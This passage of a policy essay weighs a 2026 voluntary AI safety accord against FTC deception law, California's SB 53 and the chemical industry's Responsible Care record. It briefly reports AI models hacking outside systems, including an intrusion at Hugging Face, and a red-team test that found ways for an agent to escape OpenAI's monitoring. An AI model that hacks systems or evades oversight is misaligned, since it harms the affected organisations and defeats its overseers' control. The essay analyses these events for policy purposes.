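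But the accord is a step back on public reporting, since none of its four points requires a company to publish anything. Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would report to company boards. If a company never hires an auditor, or hires one and ignores the findings, the public may not learn of it unless an insider discloses it. A lapse in this pledge would be harder to detect than Mistral's failure to publish a framework.

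The missing deadline makes this worse, because a signatory with no auditor a year from now can say it is still choosing one. Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that pledges state what would count as evidence of compliance, but the accord doesn't do this either.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it. Trump defended letting companies police themselves partly on practical grounds, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He has a point, since the people who understand a frontier model best mostly work for the company that built it. But the accord calls for outsiders to assess the controls, so its drafters evidently thought outsiders could do at least some of the work.

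The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Supporters of this approach can also cite House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report on AI, and that consensus on a law was "elusive". A pledge can take effect the day companies sign it, and the companies can change their methods as the technology changes without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

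The libertarian Cato Institute was more measured. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Zuckerberg and Amodei, two of the signatories, both described the accord as a beginning, with Zuckerberg saying "this is a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord's vagueness is forgivable if it is a first step and something firmer follows, but if it is the whole policy, the companies have to fill in every gap themselves.

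Critics focused on the lack of penalties. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes a pact that leaves enforcement to the AI companies, even as calls for regulation were growing within the industry itself. CBS News also noted growing calls for tighter guardrails when it reported the signing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. In his view, a pledge does not change the competition that pushes companies to take risks.

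The critics got some evidence on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had employees doing something like the job in the accord's second point, but executives overruled them. The fourth point could help because it gives an internal team a way to reach the board, but only if the team's report arrives before the executives decide. The accord doesn't specify how often the committee must receive reports.

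### What followed by December

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither body is known to have been assigned to check whether companies keep the accord.

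Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to following through, by giving outside evaluators a continuing presence inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI (2026) described a broader but looser arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

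METR's staff are somewhat less independent than the comparison to bank examiners suggests. Bank examiners work for a government agency, and a bank can't remove them. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and they depend on its continued goodwill much as AISI does. But they have an advance agreement that they can publish, which AISI often lacks.

METR soon published unfavourable findings about the companies hosting it. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. The month before, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) described a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. Two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found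 that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In response, OpenAI has extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. The test is the sort of check that the accord's third point describes.

The accord probably did not cause these agreements. The METR test examined OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July, ten weeks before the signing, so OpenAI was opening its controls to outsiders for other reasons. Anthropic announced its agreement only sixteen days after the signing, which left very little time to negotiate employee-level access from scratch. No similar announcement from Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI is publicly known, though such announcements would be expected if the accord were the cause. The run of hacking incidents more likely prompted both the accord and the agreements. The accord may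 still make it more awkward for the two companies to end the agreements.

By early December several of the same companies had signed another pledge, a set of ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Dumfries House Principles are named after the Scottish house where King Charles hosted the first meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after two months of negotiation. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. Four of those five had signed Trump's accord less than ten weeks earlier.

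### When a broken pledge becomes a deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. It has no general power to make companies keep their promises, but section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To show deception, the FTC has to establish three things, set out in its 1983 policy statement on the subject:

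1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It would have misled consumers who were behaving reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and claims about safety.

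The FTC has used this power against broken promises. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their personal information. When the company failed in 2000, it put its customer list up for sale, and the FTC sued. Like safety pledges, the promise was about future conduct. But Toysmart's customers had handed over their details under that promise, so its connection to what they did was obvious.

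That connection is much weaker for most AI safety pledges. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute passes the first test if Kahn's sources are right and OpenAI told the public otherwise. Its 2024 statement that it continued to uphold the commitment is easier to test than the original promise, because it describes what the company was doing at the time. The problem is materiality, since the FTC would have to argue that people choosing a chatbot care how many chips the company spends on aligning superintelligence. Some surely do, but OpenAI could reply that the pledge concerned research on future systems, not the safety of the product customers were buying.

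The FTC would have a poor case over Anthropic's reported assurances about the frontier, because Amodei is said to have given them in private. The promise to give AISI access was public, but few American customers had probably heard of it. The FTC could much more easily pursue a company that falsely claimed on a product page that AISI had tested a model before release, or that sold its models by falsely claiming to follow the 2026 accord. Each signatory has made a public statement that the FTC could compare with its conduct, but because the accord has no deadline, it would be hard to show that the statement was false on any given day.

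The FTC can also get evidence that outsiders can't, because it can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify. It could settle the argument about OpenAI's compute by demanding the superalignment team's quarterly budgets.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to win money back for customers. Most cases end in a settlement called a consent order, which often lasts twenty years. A company that breaks the order faces a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A consent order can therefore make a voluntary promise binding, but usually only after the company has been caught breaking it.

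At the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the FTC, which was already investigating AI companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas over possible violations of consumer protection law. The inquiry had begun that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

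None of the known subjects is a lapsed pledge, and there is no public evidence that the FTC has asked about the 20 percent, the White House commitments or access for AISI. A request for documents on safeguards could easily lead investigators to a company's promises about them. But the incidents are a more natural target, because they affected real organisations and the companies have admitted them.

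Only the FTC can enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a customer who feels deceived has to either persuade the agency to act or sue under a state's consumer law. US securities law separately lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue over important false statements in the prospectus, and Anthropic has prepared one. A safety pledge that a company repeats in its prospectus therefore carries more legal risk than the same words in a blog post. This does little for anyone who relied on Anthropic's earlier private assurances. An early investor would struggle to show a loss, because the company, by Basu's account, has laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

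### What California's law can enforce

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

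Under the rule about changes, a company may still weaken its framework, but only through a formal revision. It breaks the law if it quietly stops following the published text.

Of the earlier pledges, the Seoul commitments fit SB 53 best, since they too concern frameworks and reports. Google could still defend a preview release with an argument it has already used, because the law does not count a model as deployed if the company makes it available mainly to develop or evaluate it. A court might well reject this defence for a preview as widely available as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law does not cover Mistral's missing framework unless Mistral crosses both the revenue and the computing thresholds.

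SB 53 does not cover most of the other pledges in dispute. It does not require a company to spend a share of its compute on safety, stay behind its rivals or let AISI test a model. A company must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were. The law also does not cover the 2023 promises to study discrimination, work on climate change or pay people who find flaws.

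A company can bring any of these promises under the law by writing it into its safety framework. If OpenAI had put the 20 percent pledge in its framework and the law had existed at the time, the refusals Kahn described could have exposed it to penalties. But the law also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of its framework and make them in blog posts instead.

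One provision of the law goes further and prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risks from its frontier models or how it manages those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed today to be keeping an old pledge about catastrophic risk, knowing that it wasn't, could be liable for the claim, though not for the lapse itself. Saying nothing would be safer, so the provision may discourage companies from reporting on pledges they have dropped.

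The penalties are small compared with the money AI companies raise. One million dollars is one thirty-thousandth of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026. An official finding that a company had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more than the fine, by driving away customers and drawing closer attention from other regulators. Congress has tried to override state AI laws before, and a successful attempt could remove these duties without replacing them.

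Private plaintiffs can't sue to enforce SB 53 directly, but they can cite it in suits brought under other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that the intrusion broke a California computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its models acted on their own. The case doesn't depend on any pledge, because people can sue over harm they suffer whatever the company promised. Such suits don't help when a pledge lapses without injuring anyone in particular.

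### How a similar promise worked in the chemical industry

Industries have tried policing themselves without penalties before, and the chemical industry's attempt is among the best studied. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Facing public anger and the prospect of tighter regulation, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. Members had to commit to principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. During the programme's first decade, no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

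King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used 1987–1996 data on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories have to report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. This gave each company a score for how clean it was relative to its peers, which they used to compare the improvement of members with that of companies that had never joined.

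Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can get the reputation that comes with membership while leaving the expensive work to others.

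Since dirtier companies were more likely to join, members might have done worse for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data up to 2001. They estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. Two studies with different methods therefore found no benefit from membership.

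The 2026 accord is similar in some respects. Both followed alarming incidents, came while politicians were under pressure to regulate, and set no penalty for failing to comply. The reputational reward is also similar, since a signatory can tell customers and legislators that it takes safety seriously.

The accord calls for an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in the years that King and Lenox studied. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory, which suggests that its members had come to see self-assessment as inadequate. Six large AI companies are easier to watch than well over a hundred chemical manufacturers, and reporters follow them closely. These are reasons to expect somewhat better results from the accord, provided the companies appoint the auditors.

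The AI companies' conduct is harder to check than the chemical companies' was. King and Lenox could show that the chemical companies were falling short because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions in the same form, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. There is no such record of how often AI models escape their controls. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own disclosures, so a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them can appear less safe than one that doesn't look. Most of the leading American developers have also signed the accord, so there are few comparable companies outside it to measure them against.
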